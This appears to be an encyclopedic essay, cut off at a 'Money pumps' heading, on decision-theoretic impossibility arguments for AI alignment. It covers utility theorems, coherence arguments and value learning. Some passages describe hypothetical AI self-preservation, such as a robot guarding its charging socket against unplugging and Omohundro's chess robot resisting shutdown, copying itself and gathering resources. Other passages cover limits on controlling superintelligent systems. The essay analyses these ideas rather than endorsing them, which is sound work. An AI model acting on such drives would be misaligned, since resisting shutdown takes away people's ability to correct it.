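# Impossibility arguments for AI alignment from the structure of choice, utility and outcomes

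## The argument, and the decision theory behind it

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what the people who build and use them want. Most of this work develops ways to train systems, test them, and correct them when they go wrong. Proponents of impossibility arguments instead try to prove that no method can achieve a particular goal of alignment, because the goal conflicts with itself or with what an AI system must be to be useful. One family of these arguments starts from the nature of choice. Their proponents argue that anything that chooses must prefer some results to others, and that the structure of preferences, which mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied since the 1920s, rules out some of the values that people would most like an advanced AI system to have.

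In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Whatever chooses must rank the outcomes it could bring about.
2. Such a ranking has certain formal properties.
3. No ranking with those properties can express what people want of an AI system.
4. So nobody can build a capable agent that has what people want of it.

The first two premises come from decision theory, the study of how the beliefs, desires and choices of an agent (anything that can deliberate and act) fit together. Versions of the argument differ mainly in the content of premise 3. Some writers use the wish that an AI system should accept being switched off, some use moral principles that most people hold, and some use the many goods that people care about and will not trade against each other at a fixed rate. Every version depends heavily on the word "must" in premise 1. It can have at least three meanings, and distinguishing them requires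 knowing what decision theorists have proved.

### States, acts and outcomes

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) introduced the standard vocabulary in *Foundations of Statistics* with the example of an omelet. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

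| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Each column is a state of the world, a description of how things stand that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. The cook neither controls nor knows which state is true. Each entry is an outcome, a complete description of how things turn out in every respect the chooser cares about. (Savage called outcomes "consequences" and let them cover money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God.) Each row is an act, a rule that assigns one outcome to each state. Savage would count two acts as the same act if they led to the same outcome in every state.

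The phrase "as far as the chooser cares" means that the description of an outcome must include everything that matters to the person choosing, but the formalism does not specify what that is. The bottom row contains two different outcomes if the cook minds waste, and only one otherwise. Savage also used this freedom of description to deal with apparent gaps in his scheme. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, there are four states instead of two. If a ruined omelet would raise the question of what to eat, "break into bowl" splits into several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast in case of disaster. A plan for a whole sequence of decisions thus counts as a single act, though Savage admitted that he had no general rule for how much of the world a model should include.

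The scheme applies fairly easily to machines. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies it to refund decisions of the kind companies now hand to AI systems. The states cover the price of the item, whether it is defective, and whether the customer is telling the truth. The acts are to refund at once, to refuse, or to ask the customer to send the product back for assessment, which serves the same purpose as the saucer. Each outcome records the retailer's gain or loss and whether the decision followed the returns policy.

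If the cook knows how likely the egg is to be rotten, breaking it into the bowl is a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A preference relation is the set of all pairs of options in which the chooser considers the first at least as good as the second.

### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose the cook can rank a finite list of options, with no gaps or cycles. We can then give each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. Two options have the numbers 2 and 4, and another two have 0 and 5. An even gamble over the first pair averages 3 and one over the second pair averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If we replace the 5 with a 10, the order of the four options stays the same,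 so the new numbers are as legitimate as the old ones. But the second gamble now averages 5 and looks better than the first. Evaluating risky choices therefore requires numbers that also measure how far apart the options are.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where such numbers can come from. They considered preferences over lotteries instead of preferences over sure things alone, and they laid down four conditions:

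- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or holds them exactly equal in value.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery with only A and C as prizes is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them with the same third option in the same proportion.

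The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a real number u(O) to each outcome O, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is p₁u(O₁) + … + pₙu(Oₙ). Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem.

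The omelet example shows how utilities are assigned. Suppose the six-egg omelet is the best outcome, with utility 1, and the ruined bowl is the worst, with utility 0. Suppose also that the cook does not mind wasting an egg. To find the utility of the five-egg omelet, B, we offer the cook lotteries between the best and worst outcomes, raising the chance of the best until the cook finds the lottery exactly as good as B. By continuity, such a chance exists. If it is 70%, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

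Suppose next that half the eggs in the carton are rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is then an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with an expected utility of 0.5. Throwing it away is better, because it yields B for certain, with a utility of 0.7. B is equivalent to a 70% chance of the best outcome, and independence makes that better than a 50% chance, so by transitivity the cook prefers B to the even gamble without having to compare the two directly. If washing a saucer lowers the utility of any outcome by 0.05, inspecting the egg in a saucer first yields 0.95 or 0.65 with equal chances. The average is 0.8, which is higher than for either of the other choices. Breaking the egg straight into the bowl becomes the best choice only when the egg is more than about 93% likely to be good.

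The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, B would get 3.8, and every comparison between lotteries would come out the same. The theorem fixes only the relative size of the gaps between outcomes, not an absolute level, and it gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two cooks may make all the same choices and have the same utility numbers, even though one loves the six-egg omelet and the other finds it merely the least bad option. So the designer of an AI system that is to serve both of them cannot add up their utilities without a further ethical assumption.

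The theorem also does not describe what happens inside the agent. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) uses the usual cautious wording, that an agent whose preferences meet the conditions behaves "as if" it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. The cook can meet them without knowing what a utility function is. Levine also allows the outcomes to be histories, meaning complete sequences of the states and actions an agent passes through. The theorem holds either way, but the choice matters for the argument against alignment, because a preference about how an agent reaches its results looks very different from a preference about the results.

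Each of the four conditions can be disputed. Continuity can seem absurd when one outcome is death, because many people say they would not accept even a tiny chance of dying for $10. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample to independence that is harder to dismiss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, and many now choose the chance of $2,500.

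The second pair, however, is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options. Preferring the certain sum in the first pair implies that 0.34 u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0). The preference in the second pair implies that it is smaller. No utility function over these sums of money is consistent with both choices, yet many people see nothing irrational in their choices even after hearing the conflict explained.

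### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but real decision-makers seldom have them. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may know the region's weather statistics, but she still has to judge whether they apply that day. Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences between acts.

Savage inferred probabilities from preferences between bets. If the cook would rather bet on the sixth egg being good than on its being rotten, for the same prize, the cook must think a good egg more likely. To make such inferences safe, Savage assumed that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event the cook prefers to bet on, and that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. He also assumed a counterpart of independence, which he called the sure-thing principle, under which an agent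 comparing two acts ignores the states in which they lead to the same outcome. From these assumptions, together with an ordering condition and two technical ones, he proved that exactly one assignment of probabilities to states fits the agent's preferences. Each act can then be treated as a lottery over outcomes, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the utilities.

Savage's result requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that makes a fresh six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later built a theory without such nonsensical acts. But in his theory the agent's preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities, and two sets that fit the preferences equally well can even differ on which of two events is more likely.

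Savage's theorem starts from a preference between every pair of conceivable acts, whereas a record of an AI system's behaviour contains only the choices the system happened to face. The theorem therefore does not show that an observer can recover the system's beliefs and goals by watching it. According to Levine, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many different pairings of a goal with a model lead to the same behaviour.

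### Three readings of "must"

The theorems show that premise 1 of the argument, that whatever chooses must rank the outcomes it could bring about, covers three quite different claims.

The mildest is that an observer can always ascribe a utility function to whatever chooses. Some economists identify preference with choice itself, a position known as revealed preference theory. On that view completeness is guaranteed, since an agent that has to pick something prefers whatever it picks. Savage similarly wanted decisions, not introspection, to determine what a person prefers. The observer can also adjust the list of outcomes. If somebody's answers to Allais's questions violate independence, the observer can remove the violation by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* records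 critics' worry that someone who may redescribe outcomes this freely can make any preference look rational. The worry is more serious for the argument about AI, because if some utility function fits any behaviour, then one fits the behaviour that people want, and premise 3 looks false.

A second reading is that an agent has a utility function if its preferences meet the conditions. The theorems prove this, and nobody disputes it, but it leaves open whether any particular agent meets the conditions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) distinguish a descriptive use of decision theory, on which agents do have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility, from a normative use, on which they ought to. Neither is quite what an argument about AI needs, because a psychological theory of human beings may not hold for a machine, and a machine can fail to do what the normative theory says it ought to.

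Even the "ought" is less secure than textbooks suggest. Many philosophers deny that a rational person must have complete preferences. For example, a reasonable person probably doesn't have to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. On this view, rationality constrains the judgments people make without requiring them to make any. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions.

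The remaining reading is a prediction that capable agents will come to satisfy the conditions, whatever they were like to begin with. Levine offers two reasons to expect this. First, an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way round a cycle and end up poorer than it began, so competition may favour agents without such flaws. Second, developers train AI agents mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function gives the agent's actions numerical scores, so an objective is present from the start.

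He qualifies both. Agents trained on a reward often do not adopt that reward as their goal, especially when they later work in conditions unlike their training. The classical picture also assumes unlimited computation, but no real machine can update its beliefs exactly or search an exponentially large space of histories. Still, the argument must be read as a prediction if it is to establish limits on real machines. Only this reading can be tested against evidence, so the behaviour of trained systems matters to the dispute.

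The argument can seem stronger than it is when it switches between these readings of "must". Premise 1 is nearly undeniable on the ascription reading, the formal properties in premise 2 come from the conditional reading, and the conclusion about every capable agent relies on the predictive one. A proponent has to pick one reading and defend all the premises on it.

### What an impossibility theorem proves

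Representation theorems show that a utility function exists for preferences that meet certain conditions. An impossibility theorem instead proves that a list of conditions cannot all hold at once, without showing which condition fails.

Suppose the designers of a delivery robot want its preferences to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. They also want it to prefer a punctual parcel to a late one when nothing else is at stake, and never to accept any chance of killing somebody, however small, for the sake of punctuality. These requirements conflict. A death ranks below a late parcel, and a late parcel ranks below a punctual one, so by continuity some lottery between a death and a punctual parcel is exactly as good as a late parcel. The chance of death in that lottery, p, cannot be zero, because the robot would then be certain of a punctual parcel, which it prefers to a late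 one. If the chance of death is above zero but below p, the robot will prefer the lottery to a late parcel, and so will risk killing somebody for the sake of punctuality.

The designers can avoid the conflict by giving up any one of their wishes. They might weaken the prohibition and set p at one in a trillion, which puts the utility of a late parcel at 0.999999999999 on a scale where a death is 0 and a punctual parcel is 1. That would be strict enough for many purposes. Or they might drop continuity and give the robot lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration always comes first and the others only break ties. Philosophers have tried to model absolute moral prohibitions this way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that very many acts carry some tiny chance of killing an innocent person. A robot that put avoiding that chance above everything else might never leave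 the depot. Or the designers could stop caring about punctuality, but then nobody would buy the robot, even though it would be safe.

In their treatment of AI shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues drop continuity by ranking the instruction to shut down lexically above every task. Elsewhere in the same work they also drop completeness, so that a person whose preferences the system is learning can decline to compare two options. Impossibility theorems of this sort are useful even to people who expect to avoid their conclusions, because we can ask which assumption any proposal for safe AI breaks. If it breaks none, either the proposal or the proof contains a mistake.

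*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts some forty theorems and conjectures into five groups. Deduction covers limits on what anyone can prove, and induction covers limits on what anyone can infer from finite experience. Indistinguishability covers cases in which different causes produce identical data. Tradeoffs are sets of desirable properties that nobody can have together, and intractability means having too little time, memory or computing power. The arguments from preference mostly belong with the tradeoffs. That group includes the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting procedure has every property we would want, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about the ethics of population size, and Peter Eckersley's application of such results to AI alignment.

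The boundaries between the categories are imprecise. Results about switching off an agent appear under deduction, with a note that they hold only under limited assumptions, but several of the works cited for them rely on arguments about what the agent prefers. Goodhart's law, which describes the problems with using numerical proxies for success, appears under induction, but it is relevant to any attempt to write down a utility function for a machine.

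Several results in the deduction group build on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will halt. Rice's theorem extends this to other properties of what programs do. If "harms people" is such a property, then no general procedure can recognise every harmful program in advance, and some writers conclude that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability. This reasoning doesn't depend on preferences, so it would apply even to a program with no goals.

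It also proves less than it may appear to. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees but leave probabilistic ones possible. They also observe that one of the proofs, meant to show that humans cannot control a superior intelligence, applies equally to controlling any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to an agent's control over itself. They take this as a sign that the notion of control needs more work.

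Settling for high probability does not help the designers of the delivery robot, because their three requirements are inconsistent. The requirements would remain inconsistent even if the designers could inspect every line of the robot's program and predict its every move.

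## The view that every chooser has a utility function, and what follows if any behaviour fits one

On the mildest reading of premise 1, an observer can always ascribe a utility function to whatever chooses. The argument for this starts from the claim that when a system does one thing but could have done another, something about the system and its circumstances explains the difference. We can call that its basis of selection. The basis may be unconscious, unwritten or silly. For example, a cook might break every egg straight into the bowl out of habit, or choose by tossing a coin, and the habit or the coin toss would be the basis. Anyone who denies that a chooser has a basis would have to describe a choice that nothing in the chooser helped to produce, and it is hard to see why that would count as the chooser's choice.

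A chooser can have a basis for selecting acts without ranking outcomes, so showing that it has a basis does not show that it has a utility function. A cook acting from habit, for example, may have no view about omelets. Some reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward each action will bring and take the action with the highest estimate. Others store only the probability of each action and raise or lower it depending on the reward that follows. These can work without any record of what an outcome is worth.

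### Landry's argument

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, begins an impossibility argument from a similarly weak premise. He was answering *If We Had Known the Atmosphere Would Ignite*, a post that proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The machine in his argument is a general learning algorithm that learns enough about its surroundings to maintain and update itself. By learning he means internal changes that make the machine's outputs better "with respect to some basis", and because the basis can be tacit, he can define the learner without mentioning its goals. He calls such a machine unaligned if its continued existence is certain to change the planet so much that humanity dies out early.

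Landry next turns to prediction, citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's proof that no general procedure can tell whether a given program could be made simpler. Landry adds that most programs are already as simple as they can be, and infers that finding out what a program will eventually do usually takes at least as much computation as running it. On this argument, a learning machine cannot predict the world faster than it unfolds, because the machine is part of that world. Landry also argues that nobody can guarantee that the machine's goals will stay unaffected by everything else that acts on its memory and hardware.

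Landry then appeals to selection, claiming that learning without an imposed goal, as in evolution, is always somewhat more efficient in the long run than learning that must serve one. Machines that serve human ends would therefore lose out to machines that serve only the needs of their own hardware, and he thinks nearly anything artificial hardware needs will be toxic to organic life. One reader of *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, an essay inspired by Landry, saw this difference between the environmental needs of machines and people as the key claim.

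The tacit basis does not support these later stages. Landry himself holds that the outcome is the same whatever goals the machine starts with. If we drop the basis and assume only that the machine changes as it runs, the claims about prediction and selection are as strong as before, so they need separate support.

In the same exchange, another participant objected to Landry's claim that most programs are already as simple as possible, and asked for the theorem and a definition of "most". The participant argued that anyone can lengthen a program without changing what it does, for instance by adding a line that stores a number the program never uses, and that most published Python programs could be shorter. A similar claim is true of strings of data. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k digits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description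 that saves more than k digits. Fewer than one in a thousand saves more than ten. But this theorem is about the length of descriptions, and Landry needs a result about how long prediction takes. A program that prints a stored list of a million random digits is about as short as it can be, yet anybody can predict its output by reading the list.

The physicist David Wolpert obtained more rigorous results about devices that predict, observe or control the universe they belong to. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes his conclusion that no device can control itself and that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. This does not rule out one device controlling another without being controlled by it. The control that Wolpert excludes is also general-purpose and infallible, and most useful control is neither, as with a thermostat that keeps a room warm without predicting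 the weather.

The selection stage of Landry's argument is an empirical forecast. It assumes that machines reproduce with variations, that human goals are always a disadvantage in the resulting competition, and that no correction is fast enough to offset the drift. These assumptions might all be true, but they don't follow from any theorem about computation. A supporter of the argument expects extinction within 500 years of the first such machine, a figure that can only come from assumptions about the physical world.

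### Every policy maximises something

The missing step from a basis of selection to a utility function turns out to be easy. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every sequence of observations and actions so far. Take any deterministic policy, let the outcomes be complete histories, and define a utility function u as follows:

- u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one the policy gives at that point;
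- u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy produces a history with utility 1, whatever the world does. No history has a higher utility, so the agent maximises expected utility whatever it believes about how the world will respond. A policy that departs from this one with probability q has an expected utility of 1 − q.

These preferences also meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The agent ranks lotteries over histories by the probability of getting a history that fits the policy, and such a ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence. If a policy uses random numbers, we count each one as an observation, and the rest of the rule is then deterministic.

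In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to argue that theorems about expected utility do not show that advanced AI is dangerous. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. Nobody would say it is trying to achieve anything, yet it maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches just as it does and 0 to all others. An agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter "A" maximises another such function. Others had made the observation before Shah, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* acknowledges. A reply to him, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, extends the observation to every object in the universe. A rock, for example, maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

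A small change to a utility function can greatly change the behaviour that maximises it. Suppose we give the robot one point for each twitch instead. Its battery lasts for 10 twitches, but if it stopped once to plug itself in, it could twitch 100 times. The robot that only twitches scores 10, so it does not maximise this function. A robot that did would plug itself in, guard the socket, and perhaps resist anyone who came to unplug it. If the robot had no way to recharge, the same behaviour would maximise both functions, and an observer could not tell which one described the robot.

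Having a utility function doesn't make a system safe or unsafe. A surgical robot that operates exactly as its surgeons wish maximises a utility function, and so would the same robot if it attacked the patients. Shah applied this point to the common argument that a superintelligent system will look like an expected utility maximiser, and that a maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function will cause a catastrophe. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, this argument implies that every behaviour is catastrophic, even twitching. Some errors in a utility function also do little harm. For example, a function that gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe would at worst lead to a stubbed toe.

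The construction also refutes premise 3 on this reading, because for any behaviour that people can state as a policy, some ranking of histories expresses it. The contradiction in the delivery robot example also disappears, since it arose only because the designers recognised no outcomes other than a death, a late parcel and a punctual parcel. A function over histories can assign 1 to those in which the robot hurried only when hurrying carried no risk to life. The theorem does not rule out this function, although a robot that follows it may still never leave the depot.

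### Restricting the utility function

Proponents can reply that they never had such functions in mind. The function u just restates the policy. With a hundred decisions and ten options at each, there are at least 10¹⁰⁰ histories, and unless the policy follows some pattern, there is no shorter way to specify u than to list them. A utility function is useful when it is much shorter than the behaviour it describes. For example, someone who knows that a strong chess program plays to win can predict that it will beat most people without predicting any of its moves. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues that we can model anything as a maximiser, but that if it is a good idea to model something that way, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to us.

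Suppose we count only simple utility functions that depend on the final state of the world and not on the path to it. Under this restriction, some behaviour fits only a trivial utility function. For example, the twitching robot sits in front of two buttons, and its twitch always presses the left one. On Monday the left button lights a lamp and the right button leaves the room dark. On Tuesday somebody swaps the wires where the robot's sensors can detect it. The robot presses left on both days, so it gets light on Monday and darkness on Tuesday, although it could have had either on both days. No function of the lamp's state makes the left button strictly better each time. A function fits the robot's behaviour only if it gives light and darkness the same value, and every possible policy maximises such a function.

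A preference for simple utility functions would not exclude Shah's robot, because "always twitch" is a very short rule and the function over histories that rewards it is also short. Restricting utility functions to world states does exclude the robot, but only if the world keeps no trace of what it did. If a log on a disk faithfully records every action, a function of the final state can reward the right log, so any behaviour again fits some utility function. To prevent this, we have to draw a boundary around the agent and assume that the world outside holds no record of its actions, which is hardly ever true of a real machine.

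Restricting utility to final states also excludes things that people value. Suppose two customers each end the day with £1,000 in the bank, but one earned the money and the other stole it and destroyed the evidence. The final states look the same, so an agent that cares only about final states can value honesty as a means but never for its own sake. If a proof that machines cannot share human values relied on this restriction, its conclusion would be largely due to the restriction.

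A milder restriction is standard in reinforcement learning. Designers usually assume that the agent adds up its rewards over time, and that each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed fraction, called the discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses an agent walking along the side of a cliff to show that some preferences do not fit this form. From seven axioms, the paper derives a broader form in which the discount factor depends on the situation and the action, and can exceed 1 for a while. Yet for every set of preferences of the broader form, the paper finds a problem with a fixed discount factor whose best attainable value matches the utility of the best policy. The two can differ only in how they value suboptimal policies, which an observer of a perfect agent never sees.

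Anyone who restricts the outcomes or the utility functions also needs a reason to think real machines will satisfy the restriction. Shah agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build machines. AI Impacts accepts his logical point but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals. That is a prediction about how agents change, so it belongs to a different reading of premise 1.

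### Reading values off behaviour

The same behaviour can fit more than one utility function, which makes it hard for a machine to work out what a person wants. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a reward function from a person's actions. *What Is Ambitious Value Learning?* describes the most demanding version, in which the learner has all the computation and data it needs. The data could include what the person does in a simulated world, with false memories of the life that led there. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would leave the reward function undetermined.

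Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, and p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the policy p(R), but they assume it knows this policy perfectly and so can predict everything the person will do. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy.

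A man can choose between cake and fruit every evening, and he always eats the cake. At least three accounts fit his behaviour perfectly.

| Account of the man | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes cake | 1 | 0 | takes the higher reward | more cake |
| Anti-rational, hates cake | −1 | 0 | takes the lower reward | removing the cake |
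| Indifferent, merely acts | 0 | 0 | takes cake whatever the rewards | nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct such a trio for every policy. The rational man's reward function is essentially Shah's construction, since it gives a point for whatever he does. A machine that adopted it would have nothing to correct, because the man could never make a mistake, whereas under the anti-rational account everything he did would be a mistake.

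Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that a cautious machine can achieve little by seeking a compromise that does fairly well under every reward function consistent with the evidence. Regret is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy followed. Whatever the machine does, its regret will be at least half the greatest regret that any policy could incur under at least one of these reward functions. In the cake example, rewards range from −1 to 1, so the machine's regret can reach 2 an evening if it always serves the wrong dish. If it alternates cake and fruit, and the man's tastes stay the same, its regret averages at most 1, which is the best guarantee available.

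Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simpler explanation, does not rule out the anti-rational account, though most people would dismiss it as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million digits long. Applying a planner to a reward function is a trivial operation, so any pair that yields the policy must take at least roughly a million digits to describe, and may take far more. The three degenerate accounts need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are among the simplest accounts possible, to within a small constant.

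If a planner p and a reward function R explain somebody's behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward function. The second pair takes barely more code than the first, so choosing the simpler explanation cannot distinguish what a person wants from what that person wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account we would accept as right is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of the right account. A good description of human bias has to include many details. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and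 some people who answered Allais's questions changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. None of these details follows from the policy alone, so each makes the description longer.

Brcic and Yampolskiy list the result as proved, among the cases in which different causes produce identical data. That is correct for the theorem. It is also correct for the simplicity of the degenerate accounts, except that program length depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the right account could have the one-digit code "0", and Occam's razor would then favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

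### What assumptions about human error can settle

People infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they cannot be learned from observation alone, and they recommend looking for a minimal set.

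Fairly weak assumptions can narrow the possibilities considerably. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose the man eats cake on nine evenings out of ten when the alternative is fruit. Then he values cake more than fruit by ln 9 / β, or about 2.2/β. The anti-rational account fails because β is positive, and indifference fails because it predicts an even split. If he also chooses fruit over toast three times out of four, he values fruit more than toast by ln 3 / β, which is half the gap between cake and fruit. The learner now has a scale of his preferences, up to the unit of measurement.

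When one choice affects the next, some ambiguity remains even if the learner knows β. Take β = 1, and let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in situation s. Choose any function V that assigns a number to each situation. In the usual model, the following reward function then produces exactly the observed behaviour:

R(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what might follow, and γ is the fraction by which the person discounts the next step. The full value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, γE[V(s′)], which comes to ln π(a|s) + V(s). V(s) is the same for every action in that situation, so it doesn't affect the choice. So a learner who sees the man walk to the kitchen every evening cannot tell whether he likes the kitchen or likes what he finds there.

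More observation helps with that kind of ambiguity. The learner can move the cake to the hall and see where the man goes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh's 2016 result that a learner who observes optimal behaviour under every possible set of environmental dynamics can determine the reward function except for its scale and a constant, neither of which affects any choice. But moving the cake does not rule out the anti-rational account, because an anti-rational man who hates cake will also follow it into the hall.

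Noisy rationality is a poor description of people, whose errors are often systematic. If the man eats cake every night out of weakness and regrets it every morning, a learner that assumes only random error will treat each night as more evidence that he loves cake. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and infer the bias together with the preferences. If the man also throws away tomorrow's cake each morning, such a model can explain both choices. But it has to assume that his preferences are the same at both times and that the evening choice is the distorted one. Someone could fit the same data by assuming instead that the morning choice is distorted, because mornings make him puritanical.

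It may be possible to learn the planner from data instead of writing it down. Shah described this approach on AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI risk research. A "planning module" takes in a model of the world and a reward function and produces a policy. Its errors can include biases such as overconfidence, which makes it choose actions that are unlikely to work. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. It starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic errors. The starting point is the normative assumption. It excludes the anti-rational man because it is far from him, and no data could have justified choosing it.

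If the learner asked the man whether he likes cake, his answer would be one more piece of behaviour, and the learner would still need an assumption about how his answers relate to what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that changes as trivial as the order of the questions can alter what people report about their own values. They also warn against assuming too much, since a machine with the wrong model of human reward can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

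## The view that capable agents are forced to maximise expected utility

An observer can fit some utility function to any behaviour, so the fact that an AI system has one doesn't help predict what it will do. Proponents of the coherence argument predict that capable agents will come to act as expected-utility maximisers, whatever they were like to begin with. They argue that an agent whose preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return, and that a capable agent will learn to avoid such losses.

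### Omohundro's taxis and Yudkowsky's fruit

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that systems able to improve themselves will converge on a design that follows from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), a transcript of one of his talks, gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. Before each action, the program has to decide how much each game matters, and a utility function records the answer. Omohundro (2008) concluded that, unless its designers took special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

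Omohundro gives the example of somebody without a consistent ranking, who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, turned this into a general argument about dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is a plan that leaves an agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another plan it could have followed. The argument's premises are that an agent whose choices fit no utility function and no set of probabilities will follow a dominated strategy in some situation, and that sufficiently capable agents don't follow dominated strategies.

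Yudkowsky illustrates the link between waste and inconsistency with the example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate is consistent with her trades, because she first treats an orange as worth at least 4 apples and then as worth at most 2.

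He applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more lives with the same money. Once the administrator has made every such improvement, his choices will look as if he had put a single price on a life, even if he has never thought of a number. Complications can arise when an option costs more than he has left.

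According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the argument applies only to agents with preferences that their choices could thwart. Shah's twitching robot may have no such preferences.

### Money pumps

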